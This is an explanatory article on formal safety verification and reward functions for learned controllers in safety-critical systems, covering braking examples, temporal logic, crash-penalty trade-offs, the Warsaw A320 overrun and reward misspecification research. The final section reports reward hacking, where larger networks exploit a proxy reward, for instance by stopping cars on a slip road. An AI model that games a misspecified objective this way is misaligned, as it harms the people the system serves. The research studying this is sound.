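# Formal safety verification and the accuracy of reward functions in safety-critical control

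## Control systems, reward functions and safety proofs

Formal safety verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as an aircraft autopilot or a driverless car, never fails in specified ways. The practice comes from computer science. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) note in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that engineers routinely use such methods to design integrated circuits and widely use them to find software bugs. Engineers also increasingly use machine learning to produce controllers for aircraft, vehicles and robots. Instead of writing the rule for braking or steering by hand, they write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the rule with the highest score. Both practices apply in safety-critical control, where a learned rule runs a machine that can injure people.

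### Controllers and the systems they control

In engineering, control means repeatedly sensing what a physical system is doing, computing a response and acting on the system. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, lists thermostats, cruise control in cars and aircraft flight control among its examples.

A thermostat illustrates most of the terms. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, in enough detail that also knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. The *action* is whatever the controller can set, here the heater. The *dynamics* are the law that determines how the state changes, given the present state and action. Here, they determine how fast the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not choose. *Formal Techniques for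 Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, gives the example of a house-heating model in which the disturbance is the outside temperature.

A *controller*, which machine-learning researchers call a *policy*, is the rule that maps each state to an action. In the heating model, the controller switches the heater on when the room falls five degrees below the target and off when it rises five degrees above. Between those two temperatures the heater stays as it was, so the state has to include whether it is running. The controller and the physical system act on each other over time, forming a *closed loop*. If the heater ran on a timer regardless of the temperature, the loop would be open.

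Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, put the physical side of this into one line. With w for the disturbance (their own letter is d, which will shortly be needed for a distance), it reads

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the state, u the action, f the dynamics and x′ the rate at which the state changes. Their w covers more than gusts of wind. It stands for everything about the real machine that the model f leaves out. Nobody knows its value in advance; the analyst assumes only that it stays within stated bounds.

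Fisac and colleagues reserve the term *safety-critical* for systems in which certain failure states are unacceptable, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the stakes as serious consequences such as loss of life and property. The artificial pancreas, which Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan discuss, is a good example because its control loop closely resembles a thermostat's, but a faulty thermostat only leaves people cold. A sensor reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose, an algorithm sets the rate of an insulin pump, and meals act as disturbances. Too much insulin pushes glucose below 70 mg/dl (hypoglycaemia), and too little lets it rise above 180 mg/dl, which in the long run damages the kidneys, eyes, heart and nerves. Patients wear the device around the clock with no expert monitoring it.

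Such systems are hard to judge because an action can look harmless when the controller takes it and turn out several steps later to have been the mistake. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe a car approaching an obstacle too fast for braking to prevent a collision. The car has not yet hit anything, but no available action will help. Checking each decision on its own would therefore miss the error, so any safety argument has to cover the closed loop's behaviour over time.

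### A car braking before a wall

That car, with the obstacle fixed in place, makes a problem small enough to work through by hand. It drives straight towards a wall. Its state is two numbers: d, the distance in metres from the front bumper to the wall, and v, the speed towards the wall in metres per second. The action u is the acceleration. The brakes can take at most 5 metres per second off the speed in each second, so u never goes below −5 m/s². The dynamics are

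d′ = −v
v′ = u + w

with the added condition that a car which has braked to a halt stays there, since brakes do not push it backwards. The disturbance w might be a downhill slope or a wet patch of road; in the plainest version of the problem it is zero. Failure is d below 0, the bumper being where the wall is. The *failure set* is the collection of all states in which that is true, at any speed.

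At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car gets about 2 metres closer to the wall in a tenth of a second, and full braking during that time reduces its speed by half a metre per second. Whether the car can still stop depends on both d and v. Reachability analysis finds the exact boundary by computing the states from which a controller can still avoid failure.

Replacing the wall with another car turns the problem into adaptive cruise control, which Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan count among the simplest tasks for an autonomous vehicle. It is still much messier than the version with the wall, because the car in front can change its acceleration at any time, the distance to it comes from radar, and the speed sensors add noise.

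### Rewards and learned controllers

An engineer could write a decent controller for the wall problem in an afternoon, but controllers for walking robots and city traffic are harder to write. Kresse and colleagues explain that learning is appealing because people often find it difficult to write the desired behaviour as a program, yet can express it through a reward.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of the system's behaviour. Suppose the job is to bring the car to a halt within 2 metres of the wall, and quickly. One reward function for this gives −1 for every tenth of a second until the car has stopped there, and −1000 if it hits the wall. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

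G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the next, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ is easy to overlook but has large effects. In this example, a collision 50 steps (five seconds) away lowers the present return by about 605 points if γ is 0.99, but by about 5 if γ is 0.9. Control engineers usually minimise a *cost function* instead, where a cost is a reward multiplied by −1 (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*).

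A controller's return varies between runs because starting states vary and disturbances may be random. The usual score for a controller is therefore its *expected return*, the average over all the runs it might produce. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a controller with a high expected return. Training often begins with a neural network whose settings are random, so the car at first brakes and accelerates aimlessly. Knox and colleagues describe the training process roughly as a loop with two steps: estimate the current controller's expected return by running it and collecting rewards, then use the estimate to choose a better controller. Most of the runs take place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. After enough rounds, the network learns to brake in time without being given a rule for braking distance. The designer's intentions enter this loop only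 through the reward, which she writes by hand or fits to data about what people do and prefer.

Kresse and colleagues stress that optimising a reward in this way does not formally guarantee anything about the resulting controller. The algorithm increases the average reward over the runs produced in training, so a controller with a high average may still drive into the wall from a starting state that did not occur in those runs.

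### Passing tests and proving safety

Running the finished controller many times can miss such a start. Suppose a learned controller for the car chooses a new action every tenth of a second and holds it in between. It brakes fully at every speed except between 13.15 and 13.25 m/s, where it does not brake at all. A tester puts the car 100 metres from the wall and simulates every whole-number starting speed up to 25 m/s. Each step of braking removes exactly 0.5 m/s, so the controller chooses its actions only at multiples of 0.5 m/s, such as 13.5 and 13.0, and never within the band. Every run ends with the car at rest well short of the wall. But if the car starts at 20.2 m/s, it is doing 13.2 m/s after 14 steps. The controller then releases the brakes, the speed stays at 13.2 m/s, and the car hits the wall about seven seconds after the start.

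More tests at finer spacing would have caught this flaw, because the state has only two numbers and the flaw is a tenth of a metre per second wide. Other systems may have more state variables or narrower flaws. A systematic search for failing runs is called *falsification*. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan explain that a run that violates the requirement proves there is a fault, but a search that finds no such run is inconclusive. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes simulation-based testing as generally more flexible and better at handling nonlinear systems, but adds that its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

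Testing on real roads avoids the question of whether the simulator is accurate, but deaths are so rare per mile that measuring safety takes an enormous amount of driving. According to RAND, an American research organisation, 35,092 people died on US roads in 2015, or 1.12 for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars caused deaths at exactly that rate, they would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of covering 267 million miles without any. A clean record over a shorter distance is therefore weak evidence that they are even as safe as human drivers. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating safety would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths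 and injuries.

A formal safety proof makes a claim of a different form:

*for every allowed initial state, and every disturbance within its bounds, the closed loop never enters the failure set.*

A safety proof must cover every allowed initial state. For the car, these might be all combinations of a distance from 90 to 110 metres and a speed from 0 to 25 m/s, an infinite set that includes fractional speeds such as 20.2 m/s. The safety claim is false for the flawed controller, so no correct proof of it exists. "Never" may mean for all time or only up to a stated horizon, and a careful proof specifies which.

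No computer can run infinitely many simulations, so verification software works on whole sets of states at once. In the common approach, as Kresse and colleagues describe it, the software starts from the set of initial states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach, and checks whether it overlaps the failure set. If there is no overlap, the controller is safe in the model. If there is, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set may contain states that the car would never reach. A safe controller can therefore fail verification, which is the opposite of the error that testing can make.

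*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) shows what covering "every" condition involves when the input is a camera image. The researchers trained two small steering networks in simulation and took pairs of frames from the same camera position under different conditions, including fog, night and low sun. They represented the strength of each disturbance as a single number along a straight line between the two images, which lets the verifier bound the steering error for all strengths together. This only works if someone first defines the conditions as a mathematical set. The paper leaves rain, snow, glare and dust to future work.

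Many practical projects combine the two kinds of evidence. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) do this for an automatic emergency braking system. They start from the manufacturers' guarantees for the sensors and focus their testing on the conditions that remain uncertain. The resulting guarantee holds with a certain probability, which is weaker than a proof about every case.

### What a proof rests on

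*Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the traditional task of formal methods as showing that a model M satisfies a property P, often with a description E of the system's operating environment. For control problems, the inputs are a model of the physical system, a specification, and either a controller or a set of actions from which to build one, all of which the proof takes as given.

The model consists of the dynamics, the bounds on the disturbance and the allowed initial states. Fisac and colleagues say the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis is that its guarantees depend on the model being valid. They also describe the designer's dilemma in choosing bounds on the disturbance. Generous bounds shrink the region that can be proved safe, which restricts the learning algorithm, but tight bounds may exclude disturbances that actually occur, and then the guarantee may not hold.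 For example, a proof that assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² is still logically valid when the road is icy, but it doesn't apply to the car if the ice prevents it from braking that hard.

If a controller already exists, the analyst checks whether it keeps the system out of the failure set. If there is no controller yet, the analyst needs the set of allowed actions, here any acceleration from −5 m/s² up to the car's maximum, and asks whether some controller could use them to avoid the failure set. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats the first as verification and the second as control synthesis.

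The specification is the formal statement of what must never happen, which for the car is d falling below 0. Suppose the engineers measure d from a camera behind the windscreen, a metre and a half back from the bumper. The verifier can then correctly prove that d never falls below 0, even though the car can still hit the wall. In *Software Testing and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) distinguish verification, which checks that two descriptions are consistent, from validation, which compares a description with what people actually need.

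A car trained with a reward function computed from the same camera would learn to stop in the wrong place just as reliably. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimisation algorithm is only as good as the performance metric it optimises. Optimisation and proof both start from an objective that someone has written down, and neither includes a step that checks whether the objective matches what that person wanted.

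## Safety requirements and rewards as two ways to state an objective

A safety specification is true or false of each run of the system, while a reward function gives each run a number. If the car's specification is "never hit the wall", a single crash violates it, however well the rest of the run went. If the reward function instead gives −1000 for hitting the wall, other terms in the total reward can outweigh that penalty.

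### Safety properties and temporal logic

We model a run as an endless sequence of states, one for each tenth of a second. A *property* is the set of runs that count as acceptable. It is a *safety property* if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. "The car never hits the wall" is a safety property because a recording that stops at the moment of impact is enough to prove a violation. "The car eventually comes to rest within 2 metres of the wall" is not, because a car that hasn't parked after an hour may still do so, and no finite recording can prove that it has failed. Computer scientists call this a *liveness* property. Adding a deadline of 20 seconds turns it into a safety property, because a 20-second recording is then enough to prove a violation.

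Many safety requirements in control are *invariants*, meaning that every state of the run must lie in some allowed set. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines safety in this form. For the car, the allowed set is every state with d ≥ 0. Other safety properties depend on more than one state. For example, a single pair of distance and speed isn't enough to check "never exceed 10 m/s for more than two seconds at a stretch". The requirement becomes an invariant if the state includes a timer recording how long the car has been above 10 m/s.

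Under a *reach-avoid* requirement, the system must reach a target set and stay out of the failure set on the way. The car's whole task has this form. The "reach" half is needed because a car that never moves satisfies the "avoid" half.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such requirements. It takes statements that are true or false in a single state and combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators about time. The operator □ means "always from now on" and ♢ means "at some time from now on". With ∧ for "and", the task of stopping near the wall without hitting it is

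□(d ≥ 0) ∧ ♢(d ≤ 2 ∧ v = 0)

The operators can be nested, so □♢ means "again and again, for ever". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never be in the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. Only the conference room rule is a safety property. Software can translate any LTL formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a run step by step and determines whether it satisfies the formula.

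When disturbances are random, a specification also gives each controller a score, the probability that a run satisfies it, and Alur and colleagues score controllers this way. Unlike a return, this score increases only if the controller becomes more likely to satisfy the specification.

### Penalties and tolerated risk

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −C for a crash. A controller that crashes with probability p and otherwise completes the trip has an expected return of

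10(1 − p) − Cp

Suppose a car receives a reward of 10 for completing a trip and a penalty of C for crashing, and it crashes with probability p. Its expected return is 10(1 − p) − Cp, which is above 0, the return for staying parked, whenever p is below 10/(10 + C). If C is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or one in 101, so a car that crashes on one trip in 150 has a higher expected return than a parked car. To lower the threshold to one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer must set C to 999,990.

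The same arithmetic applies when the choice is between two ways of driving. Suppose a fast trip is worth 11, a slow trip is worth 10, and the slow driver never crashes. Driving fast still has the higher expected return if its crash probability is below 1/(11 + C), which is about one in a million when C is a million. Raising C lowers the tolerated risk, but no finite C brings it to zero. If C is infinite, every controller with any risk of crashing scores minus infinity, so the algorithm cannot rank a slightly risky driver above a reckless one.

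Knox and colleagues suggest choosing C by expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10 and a death is the only cost, driving has a higher expected value than parking as long as the probability of a death is below about one in 1.16 million. This at least makes the tolerated risk explicit and open to dispute.

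Discounting weakens the penalty further when the gains come early and the crash late, as when a car earns a little for every metre it covers. At a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, a penalty of 1,000 that falls 500 steps ahead counts for 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6. An action that earns 7 points now and makes a crash certain 50 seconds later therefore raises the return. For the crash to count for 1,000 at that distance, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 152,000. If the reward for the trip and the penalty for the crash fall at the same step, discounting shrinks both equally and the threshold for p does not change.

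### Reward functions in published driving research

Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of these papers in detail. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they usually corresponded with the researchers. They could calculate the return of particular drives for nine of the ten, and did so without discounting.

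Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. For example, if a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a collision, a crash after 500 metres leaves it 400 points ahead of a car that never moved.

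The other two reward functions ranked the pair correctly, so Knox and colleagues went on to examine how much crash risk each of the nine allows. They calculated the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns, as in the penalty calculation, and converted it into kilometres per collision. For a 10-kilometre trip with the rewards 10 and −1,000, the break-even point is 100 completed trips for each crash halfway, or one collision every 1,005 kilometres. They compared the results with accident figures for US drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest gives driving a higher expected return than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. That factor leaves plenty of room for error in the teenager's estimated crash rate, which is roughly calculated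 by multiplying the ordinary rate for the age group by 37. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be judged by real-world standards.

Low crash penalties have a practical use early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a large penalty may lead the algorithm to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that the reward is supposed to define the task and should not depend on how badly the current controller drives. They suggest starting from a reasonably good controller, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

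How the researchers chose their reward values may matter more than the values themselves. All eight teams that described their process used trial and error. They trained a controller, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the reward and trained again until they were satisfied. A reward tuned this way fits one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of traffic situations, and Knox and colleagues knew of no research on what happens when it is used elsewhere. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

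The audit describes practice in 2021. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers some of the same papers and finds many of the same weaknesses. The simplest safety term is still a fixed, hand-chosen penalty, the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some papers do better, for example by making the penalty grow with the square of the speed, or by penalising a short time to collision before any impact. Most of the papers add safety, progress and comfort together without weights. Abouelazm and colleagues found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward designer could use, and the only procedure they found for validating a reward function was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues. Both reviews cover published research, so the rewards that companies use internally could be better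 or worse.

Abouelazm and colleagues also discuss ranking objectives instead of weighting them, so that no amount of comfort can compensate for a loss of safety. A strict ranking with safety first would keep the car parked, since moving always adds some risk. The ranked method they describe therefore gives each objective a threshold, which someone has to tune by hand. For safety, that threshold is again a tolerated level of risk. They prefer *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority and evaluate each drive by the rules it breaks.

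### What a reward can and cannot express

Better numbers would have fixed many of these reward functions, but for some tasks no numbers work. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. In one version, they define a task as a set of acceptable controllers. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable controllers share the highest expected return and every other controller gets less.

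No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the only acceptable controllers are always north, always south, always east and always west. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of controllers is the full set of best controllers for some Markov reward exactly when each state has a list of allowed actions and the set consists of every controller that keeps to the lists. Separate lists cannot enforce the same direction across squares, because lists that allow both north and east in every square also allow going north in one square and east in the next.

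A reward function can express the requirement to stay out of the failure set. One such reward gives 0 to each action after which the car can still avoid the wall under every allowed disturbance, and −1 to any other action. This makes the safe controllers optimal, but the designer must already know which actions are safe in each state, which is what reachability analysis computes. A reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else does not require that knowledge. If some controller can avoid crashing with certainty, the controllers with the highest expected return are exactly those that crash with probability zero. These include a controller that keeps the car parked, so the designer adds a reward for progress, and a controller can again increase its return by risking a crash.

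Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a Markov reward exists for a task in a given environment, and constructs one if it does. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, which must have finitely many states. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. When they drew tasks at random in very small environments, some were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. Enlarging the state can help. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple construction of this kind resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples.

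Alur and colleagues consider the harder problem of finding a reward that works without knowledge of the system's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown in reinforcement learning. They prove that no discounted reward can do this for every system, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run. Their proof concerns reaching a goal, but they say it adapts easily to safety.

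For example, suppose one controller has a 1% chance of crashing at the first step and is safe afterwards, while another has a one-in-100,000 chance of crashing at every step. With a crash penalty of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second scores better because it loses about 1 point on average and the first loses 10. Yet the second has about a 30% chance of crashing during an hour of driving at ten steps a second, and it is certain to crash if it drives for ever. A discount factor of 0.9999 would rank these two controllers correctly, but the ranking would be wrong again if the second controller's chance of crashing per step were small enough.

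Averaging rewards over time instead of discounting them solves this problem. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step before the first failure and 0 from then on. The long-run average is then 1 if a run never fails and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of never failing. Alur and colleagues show that safety requirements and requirements to reach a goal can both be translated into average rewards. They left open whether every LTL formula has such a translation, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives one for a class of requirements that includes all of LTL.

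An average of this kind gives a score of 0 both to a car that crashes after a minute and to one that crashes after ten years. It also makes learning harder. Alur and colleagues prove that, for safety specifications, no learning algorithm can guarantee a limit on how often it will produce a controller that is not close to the best, if that limit must be set in advance from the size of the problem and the precision required. This is plausible because failures can be very rare. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per step, failure is certain in the long run, but a learner could run for millions of steps without encountering a failure.

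### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety out of the reward altogether. The designer defines a separate cost and gives it a budget:

maximise E[G] subject to E[K] ≤ b

Here G is the return of a run, K its total cost, E the average over runs and b the budget. If K is 1 for a run with a crash and 0 otherwise, b is the tolerated probability of a crash. That probability is easier to discuss than a penalty of 1,000, and extra progress cannot justify exceeding it. Many training methods still turn the constraint back into a penalty. They maximise G − λK and raise λ whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget, so λ plays the role of C but is set by the algorithm.

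A limit on the average cost does not limit the cost of any single run. Suppose the cost K is the speed at which the car hits the wall, and the limit on its average is 0.1 m/s. A controller that hits the wall at 20 m/s in one run out of 200 and stops safely in the others meets the limit exactly.

Setting the cost budget to zero comes closer to requiring that failures never occur, because a cost that cannot be negative and averages zero must be zero with probability one. But the algorithm estimates the average from samples, and 10,000 runs without a crash rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash probabilities above about 3 in 10,000. The average also gives little weight to starting states and disturbances that are rare in training, and none to those that never occur there.

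### Rewards derived from specifications

Instead of choosing penalties by hand, a designer can calculate the reward from a formal specification. One method uses signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL that compares measured quantities with thresholds and applies time operators over stated intervals. It gives each run a *robustness* score, which measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula, as well as a verdict of true or false. The score of "d ≥ 0" in one state is d. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest score over the interval and "eventually" the largest. The score of "d ≥ 0 throughout the next 20 seconds" is therefore the smallest value of d in that time. It is 1.5 if the car stops 1.5 metres short of the wall, and −0.3 if the simulated car overshoots by 0.3 metres.

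A robustness score gives the learning algorithm more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. Overshooting by 30 centimetres scores better than overshooting by 3 metres, so the score can show improvement before any run is safe. However, the score is the smallest value in a run, whereas most learning algorithms are designed to use a sum of rewards for individual steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe two workarounds. Aksaray and colleagues (2016) added a fixed number of past states to the current one, and Li and colleagues (2017) scored each run only as a whole. With either method, the algorithm still maximises an average, which can hide an unsafe run. If nine runs stop 2 metres short and one overshoots by 5 metres, the average robustness is 1.3, a safe score, even though one run was unsafe.

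*Reward machines* can express requirements that depend on the past. A reward machine is an automaton whose internal state changes as events occur during a run, and the reward at each step depends on that state. Suppose the car must halt at a line 50 metres from the wall before driving on. Its distance and speed do not show whether it has already halted, but a reward machine can record this with two internal states, "not yet" and "done". If the controller also receives the machine's state as input, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms apply. Reward machines can also express "always move in the same direction", because the internal state can record the first direction.

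A reward derived from a correct automaton can still be wrong. According to Manganaris and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues began this line of work in 2014 with a method that used one type of automaton and performed well in practice. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues showed that, for some systems and requirements, no reward based on that automaton's acceptance rule leads to the best controller. Researchers then moved to other types of automaton.

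Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model that already has a safety proof. They adapted a verified model of a train protection system to a simulated road vehicle that should drive as fast as the speed limits allow. The key quantity in the model is the distance before a new limit at which the vehicle has to start braking:

S = (v² − z²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

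Here v is the current speed, z the upcoming speed limit (written d in the paper), B the maximum braking, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the distance needed to brake from v to z. The second allows for the worst case, in which the vehicle has just started accelerating at A and cannot brake until ε has passed. In the experiment, A and B are both 3 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds, so a vehicle going from an 80 km/h zone into a 40 km/h zone must brake from about 66 metres before the sign.

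A tool called ModelPlex uses the model to derive a *monitor*, a formula that tests whether the proof covers the chosen acceleration. Within the distance S, the monitor permits only full braking. Farther away, a vehicle below the current limit may choose any acceleration between −B and A, and a vehicle above the limit may not accelerate. Qian and Mitsch turn this true-or-false test into a number in much the same way as robustness, using the smaller score for "and" and the larger for "or". The action passes if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. An equation such as "acceleration equals −B" can never score above zero, so taking the smaller score would hide every other part of the formula. Qian and Mitsch therefore leave an equation out of the calculation once the vehicle satisfies it.

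In their basic version, an action that passes the monitor earns only the ordinary reward for driving, and an action that fails also receives the negative score. Rewarding positive scores could teach the controller to stay far inside the safe region and make little progress. The designer still has to weight the negative scores against the ordinary reward and against one another, since the monitor mixes distances, speeds and accelerations. Qian and Mitsch rescale the scores with functions that preserve the sign. One option is to cube violations, which enlarges the penalty for large ones but shrinks it for any smaller than one unit. For speeding, they instead take the cube root of violations smaller than one unit.

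They also test *potential-based shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ measures how safe a state is. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for those at the beginning and the end. Shaping can speed up learning without changing which controllers are best, so if the original reward favoured a crash over staying parked, the shaped reward still does.

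With the basic version, training settled after about 1,250 rounds, compared with about 3,000 for a hand-written reward, but the two used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the resulting controllers stayed below every speed limit, by a wider margin than the controller trained with the hand-written reward. Others broke the limit when the next zone had a lower limit than the current one, which is the situation the braking distance S is meant to handle. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a component that overrides unsafe actions while the system runs.

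Despite these failures, the method in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) lets a controller learn from a bad decision without having to crash first. The monitor comes from a model that predicts the vehicle's motion, so the controller receives a negative score while a safe fallback can still prevent the violation. The reward derived from the monitor guides training, and a verification tool then separately checks the finished network against the monitor for all possible inputs. Mitsch describes it as an open problem to derive rewards for progress from proofs that a system reaches its goal.

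## The argument that a safety proof needs a precise objective

The case for stating a safety objective precisely rests on three premises:

1. A proof concerns the specification as written, whatever its writer meant by it.
2. Where the written objective and the intended one differ, a strong optimiser tends to find the difference.
3. In a safety-critical system, one such discovery can do irreversible harm.

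The argument's conclusion is that the objective must be precise wherever failure is possible. "Precise" here means both unambiguous and accurate. A specification is unambiguous if it determines whether each run of the system is acceptable, as a temporal logic formula does. It is accurate if its classification of runs matches the judgment of the people affected by the system. An inaccurate specification is *misspecified*, and it can accept a run that those people would call a failure or reject one that they would welcome.

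### The runway overrun at Warsaw

A rule can be precise and still be inaccurate. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and struck an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. The reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Either device can bring an aircraft down if it deploys in flight, so the software first has to establish that the aircraft has landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions. The reversers deploy only if the shock absorbers of both main landing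 gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. In temporal logic, with → for "only if", the rule is

□(reversers deployed → left gear compressed ∧ right gear compressed)

The spoilers have the same condition, with one alternative: a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, an abrupt change of wind along the approach, and came in about 20 knots faster than recommended. They banked right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold, and the left gear did not compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then neither the spoilers nor the reversers worked, although the crew had set the reverser levers to full about five seconds earlier. The wheel brakes, which depend on a separate condition, began to work about four seconds after the left gear came down. By a rough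 calculation from the recorded speeds, the aircraft would have stopped just inside the runway's end if it had braked from first contact at the average rate it later achieved. That assumption is generous, because an aircraft still partly held up by its wings cannot brake so hard.

The rule for the reversers held throughout this landing. A proof that the software obeyed it would have been valid, but the aircraft would still have run off the runway. The accident report mentions no such proof. The fault was in the requirement, which kept the reversers from deploying in the air but did not require them to deploy promptly on the ground.

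That reading goes further than the investigators' findings. The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the operational limit of 10 knots, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. The Commission said that design features limiting brake use had also affected the crew's actions. The crew could not override the lock-out, and the Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. Before the final report appeared, The Independent reported that Airbus denied that a design fault had caused the crash.

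Writing requirements in a formal notation can expose some defects. After the accident, Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* translated the braking description in the crew's operating manual into formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. The accident report is also ambiguous. In one passage, the wheel brakes depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots. In another, they depend on 0.8 times a reference speed calculated by a computer, and the 72-knot condition does not apply. Anyone who formalises the report has to choose between the two. But formalising does little to reveal that "both gears compressed" is a poor substitute for "on the ground", because the first condition is already unambiguous.

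### How optimisers find the gap

Engineers wrote the A320's rule, and an unusual combination of wind, water and speed exposed its defect. Optimisation can expose such defects routinely. Because the car's distance camera is 1.5 metres behind the bumper, a driver who always stops at a reading of 1.8 metres has 30 centimetres to spare and may never discover the error. A controller that earns more reward for stopping at a lower reading will hit the wall on every run, because the bumper touches the wall when the camera reads 1.5 metres.

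Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger optimisers do more of this. They used four simulations: motorway traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, blood-glucose control for a diabetic patient, and an Atari video game. For each, they defined a "true" reward and one or more *proxies*, rewards that a designer might plausibly use instead. They trained each controller on one of the nine proxies and scored it on the true reward. They varied the optimiser's strength mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

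Some of the proxies measured the right quantities but weighted them wrongly. Others substituted a different quantity meant to capture the same idea, which Pan and colleagues call an *ontological* misspecification. The A320's use of compressed shock absorbers to represent "on the ground" resembles this. One proxy had the wrong *scope* because it measured speed only near where cars join the motorway, so congestion elsewhere did not lower the reward.

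The clearest result comes from a simulated slip road, where most of the cars follow a model of human driving and a learned controller sets the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favours short journey times and gentle acceleration, while the proxy replaces journey time with average speed. Smaller networks learned to join the motorway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 m/s, and one more is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 27 m/s. If it stays on the slip road, the average speed is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6 m/s, so the proxy is higher even though one car never arrives.

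The true reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, beyond which the controller switched to a different kind of behaviour. Three of the four were traffic proxies, and the fourth was an epidemic proxy that included health and economic effects but left out political ones. With that proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low but restricted people's lives when they could see few signs of infection.

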